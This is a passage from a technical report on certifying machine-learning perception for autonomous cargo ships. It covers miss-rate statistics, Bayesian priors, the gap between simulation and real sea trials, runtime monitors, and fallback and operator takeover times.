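They first tried this on points from two classes in a square, which they divided into 250 × 250 cells. They estimated the profile from the density of the data, and the failure rate in each cell by running the network on random points inside it. Dong and colleagues, who extended the method, report an average failure rate of 0.30 per cent when the cells are weighted equally and 0.49 per cent when they are weighted by the profile. The network made most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common.

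The published upper bound for this example, 0.4899 per cent, needs checking. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives that bound only if the figure listed as a variance is actually a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88 per cent.

Camera images have far too many pixels for such a grid. Dong and colleagues ran a case study with a simulated underwater vehicle inspecting a tank that contained six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's own docking cage. They compressed each image to eight numbers to estimate the profile, then tested small changes around a random sample of the original images. Weighting made little difference because all parts of the profile were about equally likely. Training on deliberately altered images reduced the estimated failure rate, even though it lowered the detector's mean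 average precision on the test images from 0.92 to 0.85. In a second study, with a ground robot reading traffic signs, the same kind of training cut precision from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss may make the detector less reliable overall.

The underwater study covers only whether the detector names an object correctly. It leaves out the timing of detection, position and tracking, and Dong and colleagues removed images with more than one type of object. The method also rests on seven assumptions:

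1. Images with different correct answers are at least a minimum distance apart, which the data are sufficient to estimate.
2. The data represent actual use.
3. Every image in a cell has the same correct answer.
4. In every cell, the network does better than random guessing.
5. Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
6. The estimates of failure and of use are independent.
7. When only some cells are tested, the choice of cells is the main source of uncertainty.

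The third assumption fails for the wooden boat because a cell, like the certified radius, can be large enough to contain both an image with the boat and the same image without it. The underwater study used cells that allow each pixel value to change by up to 0.06. A boat that differs from the water by 0.1 in clear air differs by 0.027 at one nautical mile in 3-mile visibility.

The fourth is risky for unfamiliar vessels. Where a cell has no labelled data, the original method takes the network's majority answer as correct. If the network never recognises outrigger canoes, its majority answer is open water, and the method counts every missed canoe as a success. Dong and colleagues accept that people might have to label such cells.

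The method tests many variations of existing images, which gives some evidence of robustness to small changes but adds no new boats. Its weighting is more useful for certification. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies this weighting to whole driving scenarios instead of images, and the same could be done for a ship's encounters.

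Weighting lets a developer test rare conditions more often than they occur. In the imaginary trial, 12 per cent of the small boats appeared at dusk. If the developer instead staged 125 encounters by day and 125 at dusk, the standard error of the dusk miss rate would fall from 8.9 to 4.4 percentage points. The standard error of the overall rate, weighted 88 per cent for day and 12 per cent for dusk, would stay at about 1.4 points.

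Such concentration can also help find faults, but only if the developer chooses the right conditions. Suppose a fault affects 0.5 per cent of all encounters, and all of these fall within one of ten classes. A test of 200 encounters chosen at random from normal traffic has a 37 per cent chance of missing the fault. Suppose the developer instead runs 20 tests in each class. If the affected class makes up 1 per cent of traffic, half its encounters trigger the fault, and the tests will almost certainly find it. If the class makes up half of traffic, only 1 per cent of its encounters trigger the fault, and the tests have an 82 per cent chance of missing it. The 2025 paper reaches the same general conclusion, that neither approach is always better.

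Finding more faults does not necessarily make a ship much safer, because some faults almost never matter in use. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues raise the concern that developers waste effort on altered images that a system is very unlikely to meet. An assessor should therefore ask whether each trial was meant to find faults or to estimate the miss rate, and should accept an estimated miss rate only if the weights used to calculate it are stated.

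### What earlier evidence can save

The calculations so far use no information about the software from before the trial. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of how likely different miss rates are, and updates it with the trial results. The prior can draw on earlier tests, the quality of development and the record of similar products.

Few assessors could justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree a that the miss rate is no higher than e, and wants to claim that it is no higher than a looser limit b. After n encounters without a miss, the lowest confidence in b is:

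C = a(1 − e)ⁿ / [a(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If e is 0.1 per cent and b is 1 per cent, reaching 95 per cent confidence requires the following numbers of encounters without a miss.

| Prior confidence in a miss rate of 0.1% or less | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

A well-supported prior can remove the need for most of the 299 encounters in the ordinary calculation, but a weak one does not reduce the number. The last row is a warning, because an assessor who already has 95 per cent confidence in the stricter claim needs no trial at all. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes the approach as feasible for certain ranges of prior belief and required reliability, but accepts that some targets will remain too high to verify.

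The saving largely disappears after a single miss. In the 90 per cent case, the total rises from 83 encounters to 539, which is more than the 473 in the ordinary calculation. The figure of 539 also assumes that the assessor can rule out a true miss rate below 0.01 per cent. Otherwise no number of encounters is enough, because under the least favourable prior good software almost never misses, so a single miss is strong evidence that the software is bad.

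The amount of testing required can also depend on whether the analysis separates misses from false alarms, which is possible only if the records distinguish them. Salako and Muhammad considered a monitor that failed once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. Regaining 95 per cent confidence took about 10¹³ more decisions when the analysis separated the two kinds of failure, roughly a thousand times as many as when it combined them. A developer should log the type of every failure, even if the first analysis needs only the total.

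The prior can also be wrong. If the 90 per cent confidence came from an earlier version and retraining has raised the true miss rate to 1 per cent, the new version still has a 43 per cent chance of getting through 83 encounters without a miss. With 299 encounters, the chance would be 5 per cent. A prior based on a sister ship raises similar doubts if the two ships' cameras sit at different heights. Counting the same sea trial both in the prior and as new evidence is also an error, and is easy to overlook in a long file. An Administration should ask for the result under several priors and without one, and should not let the Submitter alone choose the prior.

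### Errors that spoil the count

A developer who keeps adjusting the software until it passes the same test is partly training it on the test. Suppose 20 versions all have a true miss rate of 5 per cent. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would complete 59 encounters without a miss would be 63 per cent. Similar versions tend to miss the same boats, so the actual chance is lower, but it is still above the 5 per cent chance for a single version. Showing the developer which boats the software missed makes the problem worse, because the developer can tune the next version to detect them.

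The assessor can prevent this by keeping the test recordings secret and using them once. If new encounters are too expensive, the assessor can permit a fixed number of attempts on the same recordings and reveal only whether each one passed. With five attempts, each must meet a 99 per cent confidence level, which takes 90 encounters without a miss instead of 59.

Uncertain ground truth can hide misses, as with the fog images in LaRS that people labelled by eye. Suppose observers on a ship record 300 encounters without a miss, but six more boats passed that neither they nor the software noticed. The true miss rate is 6 in 306, or 2 per cent, but the trial appears to support a claim of 1 per cent. Ground truth from AIS alone would leave out even more boats.

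If 1 per cent of the recorded boats never existed, perfect software will appear to miss 1 per cent of them. The developer will want to remove these cases, but reviewers who examine only the apparent misses will correct only the errors that lower the score. They should also review a random sample of successes in the same way, and count a disputed miss as a miss until someone settles the dispute.

The ship's own actions can also obscure the result. If it turns after detecting a boat, the vessels never meet, so the tester must calculate when they would have met to judge whether the warning came 300 seconds in advance. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with cars, where a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Their calculations assume that such cases are judged correctly.

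Finally, traffic can change after a sound test. In the imaginary trial, the software missed 2.7 per cent of small boats by day and 40 per cent at dusk, or 7.2 per cent overall. If a new timetable brings the ship into port at sunset, so that 40 per cent of its small-boat encounters happen at dusk, the overall miss rate rises to 17.6 per cent with no change to the software. New fishing grounds or the start of the sailing season could have a similar effect. The developer should report the miss rate for each condition along with the weights, so that the Administration can recalculate the total when the route changes.

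## What simulation, recorded data and sea trials can each show

A developer who needs hundreds of encounters with small boats can stage them at sea, replay recordings of earlier voyages, or simulate them. *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems*, a Norwegian paper, argues that real-life testing alone will not be feasible and that large-scale simulation has to supplement it. Under the MASS Code, however, simulation should not replace full-scale tests. Most developers will therefore use all three sources, which differ in what they can show.

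| | Simulation | Recorded data | Sea trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The physics and objects that the programmers included | The ship's course, sensors and weather on the day | The real ship and sensors, and the weather on the day |
| What the developer can vary | Almost anything, including collisions | Software version, thresholds, added sensor faults | Target boats, courses, speeds, time of day |
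| Ground truth | Exact, but only for the simulated world | Whatever someone recorded at the time | Good, if the target boats carry position receivers |
| Main cost | Showing that the simulator predicts reality | Collecting and labelling the data | Ship time, crews and waiting for weather |

Simulation can run many more encounters per day than sea trials. If an encounter lasts ten minutes and the simulator runs in real time, one computer completes 144 a day. At sea, if each pass takes 20 minutes including the return to the starting position, a trial team completes 24 in an eight-hour day.

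### Why a recording cannot react

Replay feeds stored sensor data to the software as if they were live. Every version gets the same input, so replay is the best way to compare two detectors and to run the sensor-fault tests described earlier. But the recording contains only what the sensors picked up from the course the ship actually took.

Suppose the ship in a recording held its course towards the drifting wooden boat, and a new version of the software detects the boat at one nautical mile. On a real voyage the ship would then turn, say 30 degrees to starboard. After two minutes, ignoring the time the turn takes, the boat would be 1,265 metres away and 47 degrees to port of the bow, outside a forward camera's 60-degree field of view. In the recording it is still dead ahead, at 1,111 metres. Replay therefore cannot show whether the software's own manoeuvre would make it lose track of the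 boat.

Engineers call replay an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the software's output changes the ship's movement, which changes the next sensor data. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) reports closed-loop tests run for the American Bureau of Shipping. A simulated 175-metre container ship met one crossing ship and one head-on ship off Los Angeles. In ideal weather, the radar's errors were about 0.1 metres in position and 0.02 metres per second in speed. In extreme rain, the position error grew to about 60 metres and the speed error to about 15 metres per second, which is more than the ships' own speed.

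The collision warning then switched on and off repeatedly while the other ships were still outside the collision zone. The container ship turned by up to 55 degrees, compared with 31.5 in ideal weather, and passed the head-on ship at 1,137 metres instead of 701. Patil and colleagues attribute the extra distance to the uncertainty and warn that such manoeuvres could be hazardous in heavy traffic. Passing distance alone would make the run with the worst perception look safest. Replaying recorded data would have revealed the noisy positions but not the unnecessary turn.

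### How a simulator produces sensor data

To produce a camera image, the simulator works out which surface of its three-dimensional scene lies behind each pixel and colours the pixel according to the light and haze. The ship's motion matters as much as image quality. Lesy, Herremans and colleagues (2025), in *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)*, describe a simulator for ports and inland waterways whose vessels move forwards and sideways and turn, but do not heave, pitch or roll. This is reasonable for a canal, but at sea it would leave out the motion blur that affects a zoom camera with a narrow field of view.

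Lidar is easier to simulate, because a program can trace rays and calculate the distance to the first surface each one hits. *PyGemini* (2025) also drops some returns according to their simulated intensity, and can randomly tilt floating objects and move them up and down.

Radar is the hardest of the three, since a full calculation of the radio waves takes too long for large numbers of runs. ASVSim starts from a simulated lidar scan out to 5 km and smears each point into the shape that a radar beam would give it. Unless the developer adds a reflectivity for each material, a wooden boat will look as bright as a steel one. Patil and colleagues instead check which ships are in the radar's line of sight and add a random error to each position. Its standard deviation in distance is:

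σ_R = c / (2B√(2·SNR))

Here c is the speed of light, B is the radar's bandwidth and SNR is the strength of the echo divided by that of the receiver's noise. Rain and fog weaken the echo and so increase the error.

In the formula, at the test's bandwidth of 20 MHz, a standard deviation of 60 metres corresponds to an echo 128 times weaker than the noise. A real radar would probably miss the ship, even after averaging several pulses, but the simulated radar still detects it and reports the wrong position. The noise term also leaves out echoes from waves, which are the main reason radar misses the wooden boat. Passing a test in this simulator would therefore give very little evidence that the software can detect small craft in a rough sea.

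An assessor can find such gaps only if the sensor model is open to inspection. Bathmann and Hahn (2026), in *LiDAR Co-Simulation for Maritime Assistance System V&V*, note that commercial bridge simulators use proprietary sensor models that outsiders cannot easily examine or replace. These simulators are also designed to look convincing to human trainees, and *Assessing autonomous ship navigation using bridge simulators enhanced by cycle-consistent adversarial networks* warns against assuming that they are realistic enough for testing object detection. The paper proposes first using a generative network to make the images more lifelike, although such a network can also change what the images show.

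### Whether simulated misses predict real ones

The most direct check is to rebuild real encounters in the simulator, with the same positions, light, visibility and waves, and run the same software on the real and simulated data. The table shows hypothetical results for 200 encounters with small boats.

| | Detected in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected at sea** | 164 | 16 |
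| **Missed at sea** | 16 | 4 |

The miss rate is 10 per cent both in simulation and at sea, but only four of the 20 boats missed in simulation were also missed at sea, and chance alone would produce two. This simulator therefore reproduces the average miss rate but is nearly useless for identifying which boats are in danger. Even the agreement on the average is uncertain, because the 95 per cent margin on the difference between the two rates is about 5.5 percentage points, more than the maximum miss rate that the specimen requirement allows.

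The developer should make this comparison using encounters that were not used to tune the simulator, and should repeat it for each condition in which it wants to rely on simulated results.

Researchers have also compared the data at earlier and later stages of processing. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares raw camera images and lidar points from matching positions of a test vehicle. Similar pixels do not guarantee that a detector will respond in the same way, however, and the Norwegian ferry project Autoferry (2022) proposes a criterion closer to what matters for navigation. A simulation is good enough if the tracker forms the same picture of the surroundings from simulated data as from real data. The project measures the difference with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical pictures and 1 for pictures with nothing in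 common. For a single boat whose position has the same standard deviation σ in both, it is:

H = √[1 − √((1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)) − √(r₁r₂)·exp(−d²/8σ²)]

r₁ and r₂ are the probabilities that the tracker gives to the boat's existence in the real and simulated data, and d is the distance between the two estimated positions. Suppose r₁ is 0.9 and σ is 10 metres. If the simulated boat has the same r but appears 40 metres away, H is 0.88. If the simulated data produce no track at all, H is only 0.83. A harmless shift thus counts for more than a lost boat. Autoferry itself calls the measure unforgiving, because false alarms, constant offsets and poor speed estimates can all raise it. A low value is reassuring, but a high one needs investigation before anyone can say what is wrong.

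In *Hellinger Metrics for Validating High Fidelity Simulators Using Target Tracking*, Vasstein, Helgesen and Brekke applied the method to real and synthetic lidar data. Similar tracking results on real and simulated data can still be misleading. *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (2021) studied car radar, and one of its models spread echoes evenly along the outline of the target. The tracker followed the target about as closely as it did with real data, partly because evenly spread echoes make a target easy to locate.

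Few published maritime studies have measured the gap between simulated and real performance. *SimuShips* (2022) reports that adding simulated images to real ones in training raised a ship detector's recall by 2.9 per cent, but this result does not compare miss rates on simulated and real images. Bathmann and Hahn generated data from two virtual lidars in step with the research vessel Sally as it passed through a lock at Emden, but the experiment did not compare these with real lidars. For road scenes, Fokkinga (2024) found that simulation can approximate a detector's real performance, though judging whether a given simulation does so remains difficult. A Submitter who wants credit for simulated encounters will therefore have to measure the gap for its own sensors.

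### An automated search for failures

Even an imperfect simulator is useful for finding weaknesses, because a program can use the results of earlier runs to choose each new one. Torben and colleagues (2022) developed such a method in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* and tried it on the collision-avoidance system of a small, fast vessel. The example below applies their method to the cargo ship, using illustrative numbers.

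The tester first chooses the scenario parameters, such as a wooden boat's speed and the angle at which it crosses the ship's path. With 20 values each, these two parameters produce 400 combinations. Adding visibility, wave height and the ship's own speed, also with 20 values each, produces 3.2 million, far too many to run one by one.

Next, the tester writes each requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. If the rule is that the distance d to the boat must always stay above 300 metres, the score of a run is:

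ρ = the lowest value of d(t) − 300 during the run

If the limit is 300 metres, a ship that passes at 420 metres scores +120, and one that passes at 250 metres scores −50 and breaks the rule. The score shows how close a run came to failure, which guides the search in a way that a pass or fail result would not. When several rules apply, the lowest score counts, so the tester has to put the scores on a common scale. Passing at 420 metres then scores 0.4, because it is 40 per cent better than the limit. If the boat entered the object list only 270 seconds before the meeting, 10 per cent short of the specimen requirement, that rule scores −0.1 and the run fails, although the ship passed clear.

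After some initial runs, a Gaussian process estimates the score for every untried combination of settings. This statistical model assumes that similar settings give similar scores, and it attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. Suppose it predicts +120 metres for one combination, with a standard deviation of 20, and +180 for another, with a standard deviation of 110. The values two standard deviations below these estimates are +80 and −40. The program runs the second combination next, because it might result in a failure, and then updates the model with the result.

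The search stops when a run breaks a rule, or when the model's estimated probability that no untested combination would break one reaches a chosen level. A broken rule shows that the software can fail, at least in the simulator. Stopping without one is weaker evidence, because the model assumes that scores change smoothly between similar combinations. A learned detector may lose a boat against one particular stretch of shore and detect it again two degrees later, and the model could easily miss such a gap. If the sensor noise differs from run to run, the same combination also gives different scores, so the tester has to repeat it.

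Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, let the other ships react during the simulation. A learning program steers several of them. It is rewarded for creating collision risks and penalized for abrupt turns, which keeps the traffic plausible. The program uses only the data available at the subsystems' interfaces, so the manufacturer doesn't have to disclose its code, but the program has to rely on a memory of earlier observations. The trained program also worked against a different version of the collision-avoidance system.

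Both methods were built to test collision avoidance, and with perfect sensor data they would not test perception at all. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) searches for perception errors directly, by comparing the object list of the driving software Apollo with the simulator's ground truth. Of 1,200 simulated rounds, 11 ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or a wrong destination. In one, Apollo failed to detect a deer at a junction, and the car hit it.

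A ship developer could combine the two ideas by including perception errors in the scenario, such as the delay before the first detection, an error in bearing or a gap in the track, and then searching for the smallest error that leads to a close pass. If the ship could no longer keep clear with less than 190 seconds of warning, an Administration would have a reason to set a strict miss rate at 190 seconds instead of at a round number.

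Sitorus and colleagues distinguish between finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. The share of failed runs in a search for failures is therefore not a miss rate.

### A sea trial for the wooden boat

A sea trial can test perception without a near-collision. The example requirement concerns detection 300 seconds before the vessels would meet, so the ship can approach a drifting boat, turn away with 150 seconds and 926 metres remaining, and still record both timely and late detections.

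The trial team needs several open boats of different colours and materials, including at least one type missing from the training data. Nobody should be on board. Heated dummies can stand in for the two fishermen, since the target would otherwise be unrealistically cold in thermal images. Remote control allows passes at 10 knots.

Each boat carries a satellite receiver that stores its position without broadcasting it. In their radar and lidar trial, Larsen and Mathiassen also fitted their own vessel with a navigation-grade inertial system, which measures its motion independently. For the cargo ship, an independent heading matters more than a centimetre-accurate position. A heading error of one degree is half of the 2-degree tolerance, and at 3.4 km it shifts the boat 59 metres sideways in the reference data.

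The team runs the passes in random order, varying the boat, its speed, the angle of approach and the direction of the sun. Some passes have no boat. These provide more hours for counting false alarms and keep anyone on the ship from assuming there is always something to find.

The team should also record the weather, using instruments to measure visibility, wave height and light during every pass. It should reserve days when visibility is close to the limit of 3 nautical miles or wave height is close to the limit of 1.25 metres, when failure is most likely. Once a pass has started, it counts unless a rule written before the trial excludes it. Without such a rule, the team could discard failed passes afterwards by calling the conditions unsuitable. Fifty-nine passes would fit into three working days, but the team should spread them over more days to get varied weather.

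For blind scoring, the developer hands over a frozen version of the software and does not see the schedule. An independent team keeps the boats' position logs. A program compares these logs with the ship's object list, using the tolerances in the requirement. The people who settle doubtful cases do not know which software version or weather each case involves.

### What trials on real vessels have reported

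Published trials fall well short of this design. A regulator could not calculate a miss rate per encounter for small boats from any of those described earlier, including the Lloyd's Register voyage, the NavEYE trial and the Norwegian tracking trials.

The clearest failure on a real vessel occurred in a test against a simulated ship. In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel (2025) installed a market-ready track control system with collision avoidance on a vessel, the Sally. A simulator received the Sally's real position and motion and sent back radar tracks and AIS messages for an imaginary ship approaching head-on. The Sally's simulated position was on average 34 centimetres from its real one, with a delay of about 0.27 seconds.

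Under COLREG, the system should have made a clear turn to starboard and held it. It began to turn, returned to its route too early, came into conflict again and made a complete circle. When the imaginary ship gave way correctly, the system made two circles. Piotrowski and colleagues conclude that the system did not meet the requirements. Their published turning rates of up to nearly 350 degrees per second are impossible for a vessel. These rates probably arise when the heading passes from 359 degrees to 0, so the recorded tracks are better evidence.

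The test shows that a product can reach the market with a fault that appears in a simple head-on meeting. Three runs are too few to show how often the system fails, and the test bypassed perception because the simulator supplied finished radar tracks. Since the other ship is simulated, a tester can safely continue a run to the point of collision with it. The shore is still a hazard, and the researchers had to stop one run to avoid port structures.

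### Auditing with data the developer has not seen

What the tests prove also depends on who runs them. Stach, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *VerifAI*, propose an audit procedure developed by Germany's maritime agency and a Fraunhofer research centre. The procedure checks whether a system works without examining how, so an auditor does not need to understand the inside of a neural network.

The manufacturer divides the system into components and states the inputs, expected outputs and operational design domain (ODD) of each, along with the measures and success criteria. In a preliminary audit, the authority checks that these descriptions are complete. In the main audit, it records, alters or generates its own test data and runs the components on that data. It also decides what would trigger a new audit. The manufacturer must name any public datasets it used so that the authority can avoid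 them.

This deals well with the problem of software trained on its own test. It will take more work for cameras than for radar, because camera data has no standard format at sea. Stach and colleagues found that all 18 products they surveyed used cameras. Generated test images would also need to be compared with reality, like any other simulation. Since the manufacturer supplies the success criteria, an Administration should insist on its own figure for the miss rate.

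Testing each component separately can also miss failures because, as Sitorus and colleagues note, they can emerge from the interaction of subsystems that each work correctly. The Norwegian tracker that performed worse with a working lidar than without one is an example. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud, 2024) addresses this with contracts that state what each component must deliver and what it may assume about the others. On the cargo ship, the contract for collision avoidance might assume 300 seconds' warning of a small boat. Simulation can test whether the ship keeps clear when it gets that warning, and the sea trial can test how often the warning comes that early.

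## Detecting failing perception in service, and approving software changes

In a sea trial, a position logger on the target boat reveals every missed detection. There is no such logger in service, so the ship needs runtime monitors, which are programs that check for indirect signs of failing perception during the voyage.

### Four checks a ship can run on itself

The *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) from Bureau Veritas, the French classification society, recommend automatic safeguards for missing or poor sensor data, use outside the intended conditions, and unexpected behaviour. For each of these triggers, the company operating the system should define how to detect it, how the system responds and whom to notify. The company also proposes the acceptance limits, which the society may reject. The thresholds below are illustrative values for the cargo ship.

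| Check | Signal | Threshold | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor health | Age of the latest data; differences between camera frames | No radar sweep for 5 seconds, or two identical frames | A salt-smeared camera still sends new frames on time |
| Agreement between sensors | Share of nearby radar tracks that the camera confirms | 14 or fewer of the last 20 | Both sensors miss the same boat, or there is no traffic to compare |
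| Unfamiliar input | A score for resemblance to the training data | Below the score of 95 per cent of familiar images | An unfamiliar boat resembles a familiar one, or the detector never finds it |
| Conditions against the ODD | Visibility meter and wave measurements | Visibility below 3.3 nautical miles, for an ODD limit of 3 | The meter samples the air at the ship, not in a fog bank ahead |

Identical frames are a good sign of a frozen camera because random noise makes frames from a working camera differ slightly. Salt is harder to recognise because haze also makes the image less sharp. To tell them apart, the software would have to compare the image with one from a neighbouring camera.

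The agreement threshold is based on a healthy camera confirming 90 per cent of nearby radar tracks. Such a camera will confirm 14 or fewer of 20 tracks by chance about 1 per cent of the time, causing a false alarm. If salt on the camera lowers the rate to 70 per cent, the check has a 58 per cent chance of raising an alarm on any 20 tracks. The check does not identify the faulty sensor, and a forged AIS message can cause a similar disagreement.

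The visibility threshold leaves a 10 per cent margin for measurement error. A separate visibility meter is safer than judging the weather from the camera image. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, found that their camera-only weather estimators did not isolate fog. Even with a perfect meter, the system can check only the limits the developer wrote down. For example, dusk and 4-mile visibility may each be within the ODD even though nobody tested them together.

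### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A network that classifies objects gives each type a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages. The conversion depends only on the differences between the scores. Suppose the scores for motorboat, sailboat and buoy are 9, 2 and 1 for an ordinary motorboat, and 3, −4 and −5 for an outrigger canoe, a type missing from the training data. The network classifies both as motorboats with 99.9 per cent confidence.

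The energy score also takes account of how high the raw scores are. With the sign chosen so that a higher value means a more familiar image, it is:

S(x) = ln(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + … + e^f_K)

Here f₁ to f_K are the raw scores for the K types. S is 9.0 for the motorboat and 3.0 for the canoe. The developer calculates S for familiar images that were not used in training and sets the threshold so that S exceeds it for 95 per cent of them. If the threshold is 6, the canoe triggers an alert.

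In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) tested such methods on seven types of object, including buoys, kayaks, sailboats and commercial vessels. Their best method on these images trained the network with artificial outliers, then ran it ten times per image with a random tenth of its neurons switched off each time.

| Method | Outliers accepted when 95% of familiar images pass | Familiar images flagged when the check catches 95% of outliers |
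|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 55% | 49% |
| Best method | 31% | 39% |

If five of every 1,000 objects the ship meets are unfamiliar, the best method at the first setting gives about 50 false alerts and three or four genuine ones. The second setting would catch nearly all five, but with about 390 false alerts, and an operator would soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

Unfamiliar boats may be harder to recognise as outliers than these figures suggest, because the outlier collections included textures and house numbers. Results also transfer poorly between datasets. Becktor and colleagues tried a training method that stops the network from inflating its raw scores. It reduced the share of accepted outliers from 24 to 13 per cent on a standard collection of small pictures, but raised it from 32 to 89 per cent on the ship images. A developer therefore has to test the monitor on images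 from its own ships.

The energy score in these tests applies to an object the detector has already found. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) instead assess the whole camera image. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, describes the scene in one sentence. A second model converts the sentence into a list of numbers, which the monitor compares with the lists for 1,000 ordinary images. If the closest match is too different, the monitor raises an alert.

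The method flagged all ten artificial anomalies, such as a burning dock and floating containers, and about 4 per cent of 100 ordinary images. Ten successes are still compatible with a miss rate of 26 per cent. At one image every one or two seconds, a 4 per cent false alarm rate would mean 72 to 144 flagged images an hour, probably in clusters. The method also depends on the model's description of the image, so a two-pixel boat that the description omits cannot affect the result.

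Monitors can also cover the ship's own behaviour. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) predicts whether a vessel's state will leave its familiar range as the vessel follows a path. Performance varied between vessels, which is another reason to set separate thresholds for each ship.

### Conformal prediction and changing weather

Conformal prediction gives a margin of error without assuming anything about how a network works. The developer measures the software's errors in a set of calibration cases and uses one of the larger errors as the margin. With 99 distance errors and a target of 90 per cent, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 150 metres, the software adds plus or minus 150 metres to every distance it reports, and on average at least 90 per cent of true distances will fall within that range.

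This holds only if the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probabilities. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, note that a change in conditions can violate this assumption. For example, errors measured in clear air do not give a valid margin in haze.

Taylor and colleagues chose a confidence threshold at which a road detector should miss no more than 20 per cent of objects. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Calibrating separately for night conditions brought the miss rate back within the 20 per cent limit, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

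The guarantee from Ries and colleagues held even on a dataset that the detector had not seen in training, because they calibrated the margins on part of that dataset. A ship entering an unusual kind of haze has no labelled data from that haze for calibration. Ries and colleagues' margins also cover only the objects that the detector reports.

The guarantee is also weaker than the specimen requirement. For a 5 per cent miss limit, the formula that Taylor and colleagues use requires only 19 calibration images if there are no misses, compared with 59 encounters in the earlier calculation. The guarantee limits the average miss rate over many possible calibration sets, but it doesn't give 95 per cent confidence in the particular version installed on the ship.

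### What the ship does as haze thickens

Suppose the camera and radar together meet the specimen requirement at 12 knots down to a visibility of 3 nautical miles, and haze is reducing visibility by one mile every 20 minutes. When visibility falls to 4 miles, the camera confirms radar tracks later than before, and the system reports more uncertainty about small boats' positions. At 3.3 miles, the ship slows to 6 knots and alerts the operator. At 3 miles, conditions are outside the perception system's ODD for normal speed, and the ship is in a degraded state.

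Halving the ship's speed from 12 to 6 knots lowers the visibility limit by only about a quarter, because a boat approaching at 10 knots is still closing at that speed. At 12 knots, the software has to detect the boat at 1.83 nautical miles, where 9 per cent of its contrast remains in 3-mile visibility. At 6 knots, the distance falls to 1.33 miles, where the same contrast remains in 2.2-mile visibility.

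If the developer has shown that the system works at 6 knots down to 2.2 miles, the operator has 22 minutes between the first alert and that limit. If nobody has taken control by then, the ship enters its fallback state. A sharp-edged fog bank could remove almost all of that time.

### Stopping in a traffic lane

Stopping is the obvious fallback and protects the people in the wooden boat, but in a traffic lane it endangers the ship and the ships behind it. A ship two miles behind at 15 knots would catch up in 8 minutes if the ship ahead stopped, or in 13 minutes if it continued at 6 knots. A stopped cargo ship also drifts and cannot steer with its rudder. Anchoring is a poor alternative because COLREG requires ships to avoid it in a traffic separation scheme as far as practicable.

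In a traffic lane, continuing slowly in the direction of traffic and leaving at a planned exit is probably safer than stopping, as long as the radar still tracks large ships. Small boats remain at some risk. In open water with no traffic behind, stopping is better. Before the voyage, the owner should define both options and the position and sensor data that determine which one the ship uses.

Christensen and colleagues tested a system that chooses between a few safe paths and holding position. In 40 harbour scenes, its choices matched human judgements better than simple rules did, including a rule to always hold position. They also tested the full sequence of alert, fallback manoeuvre and human override on the water. Their vessel was 5 metres long, moved at 1 knot during the manoeuvre and could hold position with four thrusters, so the trial provides little evidence about a cargo ship in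 a busy shipping lane.

### How much time an operator needs

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of remote supervisor. A backup operator follows the data and decides when to take over, while a passive operator waits for a takeover alert from the system. The passive operator needs more time because they only start working out the situation when the alert arrives.

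Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment on inland vessels that suggests a takeover lasts more than 20 seconds even in simple situations. In another study they cite, operators did worse when supervising three vessels instead of one, and the outcome also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

A captain resting on board needs minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge. In the mariners' most stressful calls, this took an average of 3.1 minutes, and they had about 8 minutes before it was too late to act. These figures are recollections from a small group, and a remote operator wouldn't have to walk to the bridge.

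If the cargo ship's system calls the captain only when a doubtful contact appears 300 seconds before a meeting, 114 seconds remain after the 3.1 minutes (186 seconds). That is slightly less than the 120 seconds the manoeuvre calculation allows for deciding and turning. An alert about falling visibility can come much earlier, because it does not depend on a boat appearing.

The content of the alert matters too. Of 37 captains, 27 rated the officer's handover in their most stressful call as effective, but only 18 gave the same rating to the bridge alarms. A better alert than "Perception degraded" would therefore give the visibility, the direction in which the camera has stopped confirming radar tracks, and the time until the fallback begins.

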